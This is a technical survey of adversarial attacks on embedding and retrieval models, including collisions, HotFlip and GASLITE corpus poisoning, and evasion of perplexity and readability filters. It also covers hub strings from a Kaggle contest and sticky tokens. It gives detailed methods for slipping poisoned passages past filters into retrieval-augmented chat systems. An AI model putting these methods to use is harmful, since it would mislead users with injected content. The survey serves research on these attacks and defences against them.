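| Summary sentences | Collision ranks first in the article | 67.9% | 99.4% |

For the paraphrase tasks, the attacks targeted the first 1,000 paraphrase pairs in each dataset's validation set. The collisions from soft words passed the threshold, and their average score on the Microsoft data was 0.93, higher than that of true paraphrases. In each of the other tasks, they also scored higher on average than the genuine texts.

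Document search was the hardest test. The search system, Birch, fetched 1,000 news articles by keyword, then reordered them by combining the keyword score with BERT's scores for individual sentences. Across 50 topics, Song and colleagues inserted collisions into irrelevant articles from near the bottom of that list. The word filter had kept the topic's words out of the collisions, so any rise in rank came from BERT's scores. Almost half of the articles reached the top ten and 86.7% reached the top 100, compared with 16.5% for token substitution.

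In dialogue, the model ranked the collision against a pool of only 20 possible replies, which helps explain why even the weaker method's collisions ranked first more than three-quarters of the time. Summarisation also limited the comparison to a single article, where the model scored each sentence and picked the best as a summary.

The comparison probably makes token substitution look weaker than it is. The baseline started with one word, such as "the", repeated to fill the string. It used the same settings as the soft-word method, so its shortlists held only 10 to 50 words, depending on the task. Later attacks check 100 or more tokens per round, which matters because the token the gradient ranks highest is so often wrong. Su and colleagues found that larger shortlists generally raised the success rate.

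Another way to search a continuous space is to change the vectors a model computes from a text and then translate them back into words. In *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2025) first train a network to recover a document's tokens from the vectors that a search model computes for them. For each target document, they then train a second, small network to shift those vectors. The training objective rewards this network for keeping the shifted vectors close to the originals and, up to a limit, for making the original tokens hard to recover. The first network then converts the shifted vectors into new text.

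The attack takes under two minutes per document, about four times faster than the fastest token-substitution attack tested on the same hardware. For a sentence about lending money at interest, one result was "you. to to to money to taxes. taxes tax." Like Song and colleagues' attack, this one is meant to produce text that a human reader would find irrelevant, but its objective only discourages reusing the target's tokens. A text can therefore avoid most of the original words and still stay near the subject, as "money" and "taxes" do here.

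### The cost of token substitution

The amount of computation that token substitution needs depends heavily on how the attacker sets it up. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas, 2025) repeats Zexuan Zhong and colleagues' 2023 attack on search models. The attack builds a single passage meant to rank highly for many queries. It starts from a random 50-token passage and runs for 5,000 rounds. Each round picks a position at random, shortlists 100 replacement tokens and keeps the best one if it raises the passage's average similarity to the queries.

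With the original code, one passage took about four hours on an NVIDIA L40, a data-centre graphics processor. Most of that time went into calculating a separate gradient for every query. The search models compare embeddings by dot product, so for queries $q_1, \dots, q_n$ and a passage embedding $p$,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i \cdot p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\right) \cdot p.$$

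The program can therefore average the queries' embeddings once, in advance, and optimize the text toward that average. This cut the time to 15 minutes. The faster version did better on three of the five search models and slightly worse on the other two. A collision for one target has only one embedding to match, so 15 minutes is the better estimate of how long it takes.

Li and colleagues repeated the attack and mostly reproduced the success rates that Zhong and colleagues had published. They counted a success when the passage appeared in the top 20 results for a query that the gradient search hadn't used. On the Natural Questions dataset, one passage succeeded 80.1% of the time against the search model Contriever, compared with the published 84.2%. Against a version of Contriever trained further on a second dataset, MS MARCO, the rate was 48.4%. The published figure was 0.5%, which Li and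 colleagues suspect is a typing error. Against DPR, a model trained on Natural Questions, a single passage never succeeded in either study.

More rounds generally helped the attack, especially when the attacker could insert only one passage. The attack tended to do worse against newer search models, although it still had some success against Dragon+, the most advanced one tested.

### Choosing which tokens to test

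Picking a position at random wastes effort because, if no replacement there helps, the search may pick the same position in the next round and test the same tokens again. If no shortlisted token helps at any position, the search keeps repeating failed tests until the last round.

Approximate greedy gradient descent, a method from Su and colleagues, removes the randomness and divides the shortlist among all positions. With a 30-token string and room for 150 tests, it takes the five most promising tokens at each position instead of 150 at one position. If none of them raises the score, the next round tests the sixth to tenth at each position, and so on. In a test on Contriever, this shortlist contained the best available replacement more than 85% of the time, compared with less than 13% for the single-position shortlist.

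The better shortlists made a large difference on only some models. Su and colleagues again built a single passage for many queries and measured how often it ranked in the top 20. On Natural Questions, the success rate against a model called ANCE rose from 65.68% to 80.92%. Against Contriever, it rose only from 91.08% to 92.5%, and a search that drew its candidates at random already succeeded 80.24% of the time. Against the DPR model trained on the same dataset, every method succeeded only about 2% of the time. The gradient therefore helped little against the most and least vulnerable models tested.

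These percentages depend heavily on the test conditions. Li and colleagues, using ordinary token substitution with longer strings and more rounds, got a single passage into ANCE's top 20 for only 1.0% of Natural Questions queries, while Su and colleagues reported 65.68% for the same kind of attack. The most likely reason is that Su and colleagues ranked the passage against a random sample of 10,000 others, whereas Li and colleagues used the full collection of about 2.7 million.

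### GASLITE

Ben-Tov and Sharif produce their triggers with GASLITE, an attack that modifies token substitution in three ways. In most of their tests, a trigger has 100 tokens. The search does not change the attacker's message.

The first change is to make several replacements from one gradient. In each of 100 rounds, the program picks 20 positions at random. At each position, it tests up to 128 tokens and inserts the best one before moving to the next. A search that replaces one token per gradient would need 20 rounds to make as many replacements.

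This can make the estimate less accurate, because by the time the program reaches the last few positions, the string is no longer the one used to calculate the gradient. The second change reduces this problem by averaging several gradients. The program makes 50 copies of the trigger, replaces one random token in each, calculates a gradient for every copy and averages the results. The average reflects how the score behaves across similar strings, so it depends less on the exact tokens in any one of them.

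The third change ensures that the model splits the finished text into the same tokens the search chose. The search works on lists of tokens, but an attacker can only submit text, which the model splits into tokens again, possibly different ones. In one of Ben-Tov and Sharif's examples, the search produces the tokens "di", "se", "rc" and "itia", which join up as "disercitia", but the model splits that into "di", "ser", "cit" and "ia". It then looks up different vectors, and the text may lose its high score. GASLITE writes each candidate out as text, splits it again and discards it if the tokens have changed. It also excludes markers reserved for the model's internal use, which a well-configured system would treat as ordinary characters.

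Ben-Tov and Sharif removed the changes one at a time to measure what each contributes. They tested how often a single passage ranked in the top ten for questions about Harry Potter on the E5 model. The complete method succeeded for 84.6% of the questions. Success fell to 80.7% with only one replacement per round, to 74.4% without the check on tokens and to 71.2% without averaged gradients. Each figure is an average of five runs that varied by several points, so the drop to 80.7% may be partly chance. The cosines fell only from 0.975 to between 0.966 and 0.973, so small differences in score can matter a lot when many passages compete for the top ten.

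### One message, one query

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested how far gradients can push a score when targeting one query at a time. They drew 50 real search queries from MS MARCO, a collection with 8.8 million passages, and built a separate passage for each by adding a trigger to a toxic statement. GASLITE's passage ranked first for every query on each of the nine widely used search models they tested.

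They later repeated it on three newer models. Qwen3-Embedding and Stella are built on large language models, and GTE-ModernBERT is built on a successor to BERT. The table shows the average cosine with the query, first for the five of the original nine models that use cosine and then for the three newer ones. For comparison, it also shows the results of simply adding the query itself to the message.

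| Model | Message alone | Message and query | Message and trigger | Trigger version ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | 0.685 | 0.881 | 0.971 | 100% |
| MiniLM | 0.016 | 0.618 | 0.974 | 100% |
| GTR-T5 | 0.397 | 0.785 | 0.957 | 100% |
| MPNet | 0.001 | 0.601 | 0.955 | 100% |
| Arctic | 0.166 | 0.635 | 0.832 | 100% |
| Qwen3-Embedding (0.6B) | 0.132 | 0.907 | 0.941 | 96% |
| Stella (1.5B) | 0.196 | 0.791 | 0.915 | 96% |
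| GTE-ModernBERT | 0.373 | 0.743 | 0.966 | 100% |

Unrelated texts scored very differently on MiniLM and E5 without the trigger, but nearly the same with it. So a model that separates unrelated texts well in ordinary use, as MiniLM does, can still be very vulnerable to this kind of search.

The older token-substitution attack by Zhong and colleagues was much less consistent. Its passages ranked first for every query on MiniLM and Arctic, but for only 33% on E5 and 10% on GTR-T5. Ben-Tov and Sharif attribute this mainly to token sequences that changed when they were converted to text. Someone who tested E5 only with the older attack would have greatly overestimated its safety.

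The other four of the nine models use the dot product, so the search can raise the score by making the passage's embedding longer as well as by turning it towards the query's. One query asked for the name of the fictional cowboy Hopalong Cassidy's horse. On the version of Contriever trained on MS MARCO, the passage with the correct answer scored 1.97, an exact copy of the query scored 2.36, and GASLITE's passage scored 4.29.

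The search takes a lot of computation. Ben-Tov and Sharif allowed 4,000 seconds (about 67 minutes) per passage on one Nvidia 3090 graphics card, and attacking E5 took about 55 minutes. Song and colleagues needed at most a minute, but their strings were only 15 to 30 tokens long and their tasks were easier. Many of the GASLITE searches could have stopped earlier because the attack had already succeeded.

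Not all of this large rise in score comes from unrelated words. Ben-Tov and Sharif didn't bar the query's words from the trigger, and the winning passage for the Hopalong Cassidy query on E5 contains "cassidy", "horse" and "name". On Qwen3-Embedding, simply adding the query to the message put it first for 98% of the queries, slightly more than the 96% for the optimised trigger. An attacker who only wants to rank first for one known query on that model therefore hardly needs gradients. An attacker would need them for a true collision, and the search would then have to exclude the query's words with a filter like the one Song and colleagues used. Ben-Tov and Sharif's test doesn't show how much of the 0.941 would remain with such a filter.

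## Collisions that read like ordinary text

Most of the strings found by gradient search look wrong at a glance, so the obvious defence is to discard improbable text before the similarity model scores it. A language model can do this automatically because it assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it. The usual way to summarise those probabilities is perplexity. For a text of $L$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_L$,

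$$\text{PPL} = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{L} P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})\right)^{-1/L}.$$

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of "the dog barked" probabilities of 0.2, 0.05 and 0.1. Their product is 0.001, the cube root of that is 0.1, and the perplexity is $1/0.1 = 10$. The model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally probable tokens each time. Replacing "barked" with "carbon", at a probability of 0.00001, raises the perplexity to about 215. One odd word would matter less in a longer text because the formula averages over all the tokens.

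A perplexity filter rejects every text whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold. Song and colleagues expected their unconstrained collisions to fail this test, so they developed two more methods to produce collisions that would pass it.

### Searching for similarity and probability together

Both methods look for a text that scores high on the similarity model and is also probable under a language model $g$:

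$$\max_{c}\; (1-\beta)\, S(x, c) + \beta \log P(c; g)$$

The weight $\beta$ balances the two aims, and at $\beta = 0$ only similarity counts. One of the methods used $\beta = 0.05$ on the Microsoft paraphrase data, where the similarity score $S$ runs from 0 to 1. By the formula, a word ten times as probable then adds $0.05 \times \ln 10 \approx 0.115$, which offsets a loss of about 0.12 in $S$. The word filter still applies, so neither method can use the target's content words.

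The first method produces "regularised" collisions. It keeps the soft words of the unconstrained search and adds a penalty for improbable blends. The penalty is the cross-entropy between the weights $\check{c}_t$ at each position and the language model's predictions for that position:

$$\Omega = -\sum_{t}\sum_{w} \check{c}_t(w)\, \log P(w \mid \check{c}_{1:t-1}; g)$$

When each position holds a single real word, $\Omega$ equals $-\log P(c; g)$, which is large for improbable text. The stated aim is to favour probable words, so the search has to maximise $(1-\beta)S - \beta\,\Omega$. The printed algorithm adds $\beta\,\Omega$ instead, which would reward improbable text. This is probably a notation error.

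The method also restricts part of the string, such as its second half, to the most frequent English words. Language models give low perplexity to repeated common words, so this padding lowers the string's average perplexity. If 15 tokens have a perplexity of 10,000 and 15 filler tokens have a perplexity of 10, the whole string has a perplexity of $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 10} \approx 316$. In reply to a remark about going to school to be a vet, one collision begins "kill veterans and oxygen snarled clearly you were a a to to" and continues in the same way. The padding makes the text even less fluent but helps it pass the filter. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) found that an attacker can get a similar effect by repeating a whole malicious message within a document.

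The second method produces "natural" collisions by having a language model write the text from left to right. At each position, the language model scores every possible next word. Testing them all on the similarity model would take one run per word, so the program adds an adjustment to the language model's scores and refines it with five gradient steps, which raises the scores of words that would increase the similarity. It then takes the top-scoring words (128 for the Microsoft data), calculates the joint objective for each and keeps the ten best partial texts.

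The language model has to share its vocabulary with the similarity model, so for most BERT models, Song and colleagues trained a second BERT on Wikipedia articles to write from left to right. This training may explain the encyclopaedic tone of many results. For the news sentence about Legato's stockholders, the program wrote "she is also a member of the united states house of representatives", followed by a few more words. The paraphrase model scored it 83.4%, although the sentence is easy to read and clearly has nothing to do with company shares.

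Other natural collisions are less convincing. For "How can I slowly lose weight?", the program generated "be able that in less long time it". For the remark about becoming a vet, it generated "then not have been an animal, or a human or a soldier but should". The second output is nearly grammatical, but "animal" and "soldier" fit the two meanings of "vet", so it may be related to the remark.

### What fluency costs the attacker

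The table compares the success rates of the three methods.

| Task | Success means | Unconstrained | Regularised | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase, Microsoft corpus | Score above 0.5 | 97.8% | 81.0% | 98.6% |
| Paraphrase, Quora | Score above 0.5 | 97.3% | 91.1% | 88.8% |
| Document search | Article reaches the top ten | 49.9% | 20.6% | 12.3% |
| Dialogue, bi-encoder | Collision ranks first | 99.8% | 92.9% | 86.0% |
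| Summary sentences | Collision ranks first | 99.4% | 90.7% | 30.4% |

Making collisions fluent did not reduce their success on the Microsoft data, where a collision only has to pass the threshold. It reduced success most in summarisation, where natural collisions scored 0.37 on average, compared with 0.51 for the genuine summary sentences. Even so, 77.7% of the natural collisions ranked in the top three.

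### What a perplexity filter costs the defender

Song and colleagues measured perplexity with GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. For each type of collision, they set a perplexity threshold that would remove 90% of the collisions and checked how much real text it would also remove. The last column gives the $\beta$ used for the natural collisions.

| Data | Unconstrained | Regularised | Natural | $\beta$ (natural) |
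|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft corpus | 0.0% | 47.5% | 94.9% | 0.05 |
| Quora | 0.0% | 15.8% | 20.5% | 0 |
| News search | 0.8% | 29.3% | 13.7% | 0.015 |
| Dialogue | 5.2% | 76.5% | 93.8% | 0.15 |
| Summaries | 3.1% | 52.8% | 59.8% | 0.02 |

The perplexity filter works well against unconstrained collisions, but on the Microsoft and dialogue data it removes a larger share of the real text than of the natural collisions. Removing 90% of the natural collisions also removes 94.9% of the real text in the Microsoft data and 93.8% in the dialogue data. If collisions and real text had identical perplexities, the filter would remove 90% of both, so these losses mean that the collisions were slightly more probable than the real text. Removing only 80% of the collisions hardly helps, since the filter still removes 89.2% of the real text in the Microsoft data and 86.5% in the dialogue data.

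Song and colleagues don't explain why the filter works so much better in some cases than others, but their settings may be part of the reason. The weight on fluency, $\beta$, was lowest for Quora and news search, where the filter did best against natural collisions. On Quora it was 0, so the language model shortlisted words but didn't affect the final choice. The news topics are short phrases such as "cult lifestyles", and they suggest that the topics' narrow meanings make constrained collisions harder to find. A larger $\beta$ might have reduced the attack's already low success there. The weights aren't fully comparable, however, because dialogue scores are above 20 while paraphrase scores never exceed 1.

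A threshold also separates collisions from real text less well when the real text contains many odd sentences. One speaker in the dialogue data says "i have a children and a dogs", which readers can understand but a language model is likely to rate as improbable. Even the filter for unconstrained collisions removed 5.2% of real dialogue, compared with none of the paraphrase data.

Later tests also gave results that depended on the data. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) used Llama-2-7B to measure the perplexity of its adversarial documents on three question-answering datasets. The AUC, here the probability that a random adversarial document has a higher perplexity than a random real one, was 0.760 on HotpotQA, 0.548 on Natural Questions and 0.197 on FiQA, a financial dataset. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On FiQA, real texts had an average perplexity of 20.1 and adversarial ones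 11.4, so a filter that removes high-perplexity text would mostly remove real documents. *ADMIT* (2025), an attack on fact-checking systems, produced a similar reversal, with an AUC of 0.23.

### Making GASLITE's triggers fluent

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested a more cautious filter, which must not remove any real passage. Its threshold is therefore the highest perplexity among the real passages. They inserted ten passages at a time and aimed them at queries about a subject such as Harry Potter. Without a filter, at least one of these passages reached E5's top ten for about 70% of the queries that the search hadn't used. The filter stopped the ordinary attack, so they tried three changes:

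- They subtracted $0.025 \log(\text{PPL})$ from the similarity score during the search and considered only tokens in the top 1% of GPT-2's predictions.
- They kept the restriction to GPT-2's top 1% but left out the penalty.
- They shortened the trigger from 100 tokens to 10.

Each version kept most of the attack's success with the filter in place. The short trigger works without any language model because the readable message in front of it dilutes its effect on the passage's perplexity. If a 25-token message has a perplexity of 30 and the trigger has a perplexity of 5,000, a 100-token trigger gives the whole passage a perplexity of about 1,800, while a 10-token trigger gives it only about 130. *SCI-Defense* (2026) avoids this dilution by calculating perplexity in ten-token windows and using the highest value.

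The penalty produces text that looks like prose at a glance. One Harry Potter trigger includes the sentence "The tree has made it so that he can't win in death struggle". Another trigger, for queries about sandwiches, begins "A sandwich sandwich is a dessert filling". Each word plausibly follows the last few, but the passages don't make sense as a whole.

### Adversarial decoding

*Controlled Generation of Natural Adversarial Documents for Stealthy Retrieval Poisoning* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2024) shows that an attacker can generate fluent colliding text using only the embeddings that the similarity model returns, without its gradients. The goal is for a document to appear in the results for any query containing a chosen keyword, such as "xbox". A language model proposes ten next tokens for each of up to 50 partial texts. The program computes the average cosine similarity between each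 extended text and 128 sample queries, keeps the 50 texts with the highest averages, and repeats until the text has 32 tokens. Perplexity stays low because the language model proposes only probable tokens.

On MS MARCO, 99% of the real documents had a perplexity below 220 under GPT-2, while the lowest value for a document made by token substitution was 1,308. A filter could remove every document made by substitution and lose at most 1% of the real ones. The new documents had perplexities within the normal range but were hardly readable. One contains "Is Xbox the new Xbox for Xboxes in a lot". Zhang and colleagues detected all such texts, with no false alarms on real documents, by asking two large language models whether a text was meaningless, unintelligible or gibberish.

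They therefore added readability to the search. At each step, the program asks Llama-3.1-8B whether the partial text is unintelligible and compares the probabilities of the two possible answers:

$$s_{\text{natural}} = \frac{P(\text{No})}{P(\text{No}) + P(\text{Yes})}$$

It adds this probability to the average cosine similarity and keeps the texts with the highest total. The probability is a better guide than a plain yes or no because it shifts a little with each single-token change, and most of those changes wouldn't alter a yes-or-no answer.

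The table shows how often each kind of document ranked high on the search model Contriever, averaged over ten keywords.

| Document | Ranked first | Top ten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sentence repeating the keyword | 2% | 8% |
| Token substitution | 55% | 69% |
| Low perplexity only | 53% | 73% |
| Low perplexity and readability | 37% | 64% |

Requiring only low perplexity barely weakened the attack. Requiring readability reduced how often the attacker's documents ranked first from 53% to 37%, but made them much harder to filter. A threshold on the language models' answers that removed 70% of these documents also removed 16% of the real ones.

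A typical result begins "Xbox is a console, but what does the Xbox console itself do". It is readable, but it is about the Xbox, so it is related to queries containing that word. The same is true of GASLITE's fluent passages about Harry Potter. These attacks show that a search can find readable text with an inflated score, but they are weaker evidence that it can find readable text on an unrelated subject. The Legato collision remains a better example of that.

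The attack also works on GTE-Qwen, a newer kind of embedding model built on a large language model. In a later version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues report that their readable documents reached the top ten for 41.0% of queries on GTE-Qwen, compared with 60.8% on Contriever.

### Readability and meaning

Perplexity can be low for meaningless text, such as "of of of", and high for text that makes sense, such as the remark about "a children and a dogs". Researchers have tried several other measures, but most of them don't measure meaning either.

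*VerTox* (2026) trains a language model to write adversarial documents and measures their readability with the Dale–Chall formula, in which a higher score means harder text. Token substitution raised the score by 7.0 points, while VerTox's documents scored close to real ones. But the formula depends only on sentence length and the share of words missing from a list of familiar words, so shuffling the words within each sentence would not change the score.

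*SentAttack* (2026) uses a language model to rate fluency from 1 to 5, instructing it to ignore content and meaning. It also reports a next-sentence score, a neural estimate of how well one sentence follows another. On one dataset, its adversarial documents averaged 0.81 on this score and natural ones averaged 0.82. The next-sentence score comes closer to measuring coherence than the fluency rating does, but sentences can follow one another smoothly and still be irrelevant to the query.

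More coherent text tends to have lower perplexity. In *CamoDocs* (2026), filtering the attacker's own text for coherence reduced average GPT-2 perplexity from 738.6 to 401.3. That is still well above 220, the level at or below which 99% of MS MARCO falls, though the comparison is loose because the CamoDocs documents were written for HotpotQA.

As a more direct test of readability, Zhang and colleagues asked three students to rate texts from 0 (unreadable) to 5 (very easy to read). Texts with the lowest automatic readability score averaged 1.55, and those with the highest averaged 4.22. GPT-4o's ratings were lower, averaging 0.30 and 3.55, but followed the same trend. The automatic score therefore tracks what people find readable.

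In a test reported in *SilentRetrieval* (2026), ten people with research experience in language processing looked for suspicious documents among 600, a quarter of which were genuine. They flagged 14.7% of the readable documents produced by the paper's attack, compared with 56.7% of those from PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack that adds the query or an optimised string to its text. The readable documents still got somewhat lower fluency ratings than genuine ones. The participants were looking for signs of manipulation, which ordinary search engine users have less reason to do.

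## One text that scores as similar to many others

An attacker who doesn't know what users will ask can't build a text for one particular target. The attacker needs a hub, a text whose embedding lies close to the embeddings of unusually many others. If a question about tax and a question about football have very different embeddings, no single text can nearly match both, but a hub doesn't need to. Simple arithmetic gives the limit on how close it can get.

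### How close one embedding can be to many

Suppose there are $k$ targets with embeddings $q_1, \dots, q_k$, all of length 1, and let $m$ be their centroid, the average of these vectors. A text whose embedding $p$ also has length 1 has an average cosine of $p \cdot m$ with the targets, an identity that Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas used to speed up their search. The best position for a hub is therefore in the same direction as $m$, where the average cosine reaches its maximum possible value of $\|m\|$, the centroid's length.

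The centroid's length depends only on how similar the targets are to each other:

$$\|m\|^2 = \frac{1}{k^2}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} q_i \cdot q_j$$

If every two targets have the same cosine $\rho$, the double sum has $k$ terms equal to 1, for each vector with itself, and $k(k-1)$ terms equal to $\rho$. Therefore

$$\|m\| = \sqrt{\frac{1 + (k-1)\rho}{k}}.$$

Because all the targets are equally similar to one another, the centroid's direction has this cosine with each of them, not just on average.

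If a model gives even unrelated queries a cosine of $\rho = 0.7$, one well-placed text can have a cosine of $\sqrt{(1 + 99 \times 0.7)/100} = \sqrt{0.703} \approx 0.84$ with each of 100 such queries. The best possible text scores only $\sqrt{0.0595} \approx 0.24$ with all of them when the model puts the queries nearly at right angles, with $\rho = 0.05$.

The attacker doesn't need to know all the queries in advance. If a new query has cosine $\rho$ with each of the 100, its cosine with the centroid is $\rho/\|m\|$, which is 0.83 in the first case and 0.20 in the second. So a sample of 100 is nearly as good as a complete list, provided later queries resemble the sample.

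These cosines determine whether the hub passes a threshold, but its rank also depends on how high other texts score. On a model with generally high scores, such as E5, a correct answer may well score above 0.84 and keep the hub out of first place. On a model whose correct answers averaged 0.2, a score of 0.24 would be enough for the hub to rank first.

### The prompt-recovery contest

A 2024 contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions, gave thousands of people a reason to look for a hub. Entrants saw a text and a language model's rewrite of it, and had to guess the prompt used for the rewrite. The scoring program embedded the guess and the real prompt with Sentence-T5, a bi-encoder, and cubed their cosine. Cubing lowers the scores of near misses, so a cosine of 0.95 becomes 0.86 and a cosine of 0.8 becomes 0.51.

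In *Adversarial inputs in embedding spaces*, Yüksel reports that vague guesses at a prompt scored surprisingly well. For the target "Convert this text into a sea shanty", "Convert this text into a song" scored 0.64 and "Make this text better" scored 0.62, ahead of "Convert this text into rap format" at 0.59. Vague instructions also often had a higher average similarity to a varied pool of prompts than specific ones did.

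Another entrant's write-up, *Solution Summary*, reports that using the same sentence as the guess for every item scored 0.63, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.86. The sentence began "Please improve this text using the writing style with maintaining the original meaning". The entrant's own language model, trained to guess the prompt from each pair of texts, scored 0.62. Joining the guesses of several models raised the score to 0.64, and appending the generic sentence raised it to 0.66.

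*LLM_Prompt_Recovery*, a slide presentation by another entrant (payanotty, 2024), suggests why joining guesses may have helped. Sentence-T5 averages its token vectors, so the embedding of two guesses written one after the other is roughly the average of their separate embeddings. Each added guess would then move the result towards the centre of the likely prompts. The presentation calls this speculation, and the explanation is only approximately right because each guess also changes the other's token vectors.

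Yüksel then dropped the requirement that the guess be a sentence. A short program filled ten positions from left to right, trying every token in the vocabulary at each one and keeping whichever gave the highest average score against the pool of prompts. After two passes, it had produced "Text this PieceICWLISHTION aslucrarea", which scored higher on average than any natural-language prompt. The program used no gradients. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, it scored about 640,000 strings. Yüksel combined these findings with a trained model and finished 11th among more than 2,000 competitors.

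According to payanotty, the winning entry also used nonsense, adding a string that ended in many repetitions of "lucrarea" to each of a model's guesses. This raised the score by up to 0.05. The string imitated the marker that Sentence-T5 places at the end of a text. Adding several copies of the marker itself raised cosines in one version of the software, but the contest's version treated a typed marker as ordinary characters, so the winner searched exhaustively for strings whose embeddings were close to the marker's.

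### Sticky tokens

In *Sticking to the Mean*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how the token "lucrarea" affects similarity scores on Sentence-T5. The word is Romanian for "the work", but its meaning has nothing to do with its effect. From 1,000 Wikipedia sentences, they selected pairs covering the full range of cosine similarities and repeatedly added the token to one sentence of each pair. Repeatedly adding "and" changed the similarities only a little, but adding "lucrarea" drew them towards about 0.8. Pairs that had started well below 0.8 rose, while pairs already above it could fall.

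They call a token with this effect a sticky token. Let $u$ be the average cosine between the embeddings of all pairs of tokens in the model's vocabulary, which is about 0.8 for Sentence-T5. Let $I(s_2, t, n)$ be the sentence $s_2$ with the token $t$ inserted $n$ times, either at the beginning, at the end or in random places. The token is sticky if, for all sentences $s_1$ and $s_2$ and for all three ways of inserting it,

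$$\left|\cos\big(s_1,\, I(s_2, t, n)\big) - u\right| \le \epsilon.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tolerance that Chen and colleagues set separately for each model, and $n$ is 8. A sticky token makes the score nearly constant, so the score no longer carries information about the two sentences. The definition doesn't require the score to increase.

Testing every token on every pair of sentences would take too long, so their detection program has four steps:

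1. It keeps only sentence pairs whose cosine is below $u$, because sticky tokens change these most clearly.
2. It discards tokens that don't correspond to readable text, or that the model would never produce when splitting a text.
3. It inserts each remaining token into five of the pairs and computes a score that is high if the cosines mostly rise. The score is lower if the token alone already resembles the other sentence, since a rise would then be unsurprising. The top 2% of tokens go on to the last step.
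4. It tests these tokens on all the remaining pairs and keeps those that satisfy the definition.

Because the program's first step excludes pairs that start above $u$, its results confirm only that a token raises low scores to the mean. The evidence that a token also lowers high scores comes from the separate experiments on Wikipedia sentences.

The program found 868 sticky tokens across 40 models. Each model had between 2 and 103, with no consistent relation to the size of the model or its vocabulary. About 7% of the tokens were special markers, such as those for the beginning or end of a text, and about 22% contained characters outside the standard English alphabet, often fragments of words in other languages. Chen and colleagues suspect that the models saw too little text containing such tokens during training. But ordinary English words such as "velvet" and "carpet" were also sticky for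 some models, so rarity can't fully explain the problem.

Chen and colleagues measured the damage by inserting sticky tokens into the texts of standard tests and comparing the results with those for randomly chosen ordinary tokens. The first four rows below are search tests, and the last is a test of sorting biology papers by subject. Higher scores are better.

| Model and test | No insertion | Ordinary token | Sticky token |
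|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-T5, NFCorpus | 28.64 | 28.48 | 13.65 |
| Sentence-T5, SciFact | 45.76 | 44.58 | 26.76 |
| Instructor, SciFact | 57.88 | 57.70 | 43.47 |
| E5, SciFact | 71.88 | 71.36 | 70.95 |
| Instructor, biology papers | 26.40 | 18.05 | 26.05 |

On NFCorpus, a medical search test, the sticky token cut Sentence-T5's score by about half, while the ordinary token hardly affected it. But E5's score barely fell on SciFact, and on the biology papers the ordinary token lowered the score far more than the sticky one did. On average across the tests, sticky tokens lowered scores by 2.23 points more than ordinary tokens. The large losses therefore come from particular combinations of model and test.

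Chen and colleagues also examined attention in Sentence-T5 to look for a mechanism. In each layer, attention weights determine how much each token contributes to every token's new vector. A sticky token at the end of a sentence received weights above 0.4 from other tokens much more often than an ordinary token did. The difference was moderate in the first six of the model's 12 layers and largest in the last ones. If every token takes much of its content from the sticky token, the average of their vectors will point in nearly the same direction for any sentence, which would produce a nearly constant score. This explanation fits the measurements, but they cover only one model, and the researchers did not test whether reducing the attention removes the effect.

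Sticky tokens don't fully explain the Kaggle result either. Good entries already had cosines of around 0.86, and a pull towards 0.8 would have lowered them. The contest's prompts were all instructions for rewriting a text, so they were probably more similar to one another than random Wikipedia sentences are, which would have made the relevant mean higher. The winner also included other words in the string and chose it for its effect on this contest's scores.

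A sticky token is also weaker than an ideal hub. If two typical embeddings have a cosine of 0.8, a text at the centre of a large group would have a cosine of about $\sqrt{0.8} \approx 0.89$ with each member. A score near 0.8 is no higher than any fixed, ordinary vector would get. This suggests that repeating "lucrarea" moves a sentence to a fixed place, but not to the centre.

### Passages for a whole topic

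Ben-Tov and Sharif's GASLITE attack targets the centroid of a group of queries, which is the best place for a text meant to match the whole group. They tested it on eight topics, such as Harry Potter, that recur in the real search queries of the MS MARCO collection. They used half of each topic's queries for the attack and the other half to test it.

To insert several passages, the attack first uses k-means to divide the queries into one group per passage. K-means assigns each vector to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the centroid of its group, and repeats. Each passage then has to be similar only to the queries in one group, which are more similar to each other than the queries in the whole set are. In the formula above, a higher $\rho$ brings the centroid closer to every query in the group.

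Ben-Tov and Sharif added ten passages to the 8.8 million in MS MARCO. On six of the nine models they tested, at least one of the ten reached the top ten results for more than half of the unseen queries, averaged over the topics. On the two versions of the search model Contriever, a single passage reached the top ten for every query. At least one of the ten passages appeared in the top 100 for nearly all queries on every model. Two newer models, Qwen3-Embedding and GTE-ModernBERT, were about as vulnerable as the average of the nine, while Stella was somewhat more resistant.

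A simulation also tested how much the search for words held the attack back. It placed the exact centroid vectors in the collection, which no real attacker could do by submitting text, and measured how often they ranked in the top ten. On every model, GASLITE's passages achieved most of the success of the exact vectors. When the attack targets a topic, the geometry of the embeddings therefore limits it more than the difficulty of finding suitable text does.

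The passages also worked outside the original test. OpenWebUI is a chat program that searches a user's documents and gives the best passages to a language model. Ben-Tov and Sharif loaded it with the seven Harry Potter books and hid their ten Harry Potter passages in the first book. At least one of the ten was among the three passages retrieved for 65% of 20 new questions, compared with 5% when the same negative message was inserted without the triggers. In another test, they advertised an invented phone brand among real and generated texts about its competitors. Ten plain copies of the advertisement never reached the top ten results for unseen queries about buying a phone, but ten versions with triggers did for 76.2% of the queries on E5.

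All these passages are related to the queries they target, probably because the centroid of a topic's queries makes the search favor words about that topic. Queries on all subjects are a better test of unrelated matches, because one passage can't be about everything. Ben-Tov and Sharif gave the attack 25,000 random MS MARCO queries and tested it on about 7,000 others. A single passage never reached the top ten. With 100 passages, the attack succeeded for 5% to 20% of the queries on most models. The older attack by Zhong and colleagues succeeded for less than 6%, and passages that just contained some of the sample queries never succeeded.

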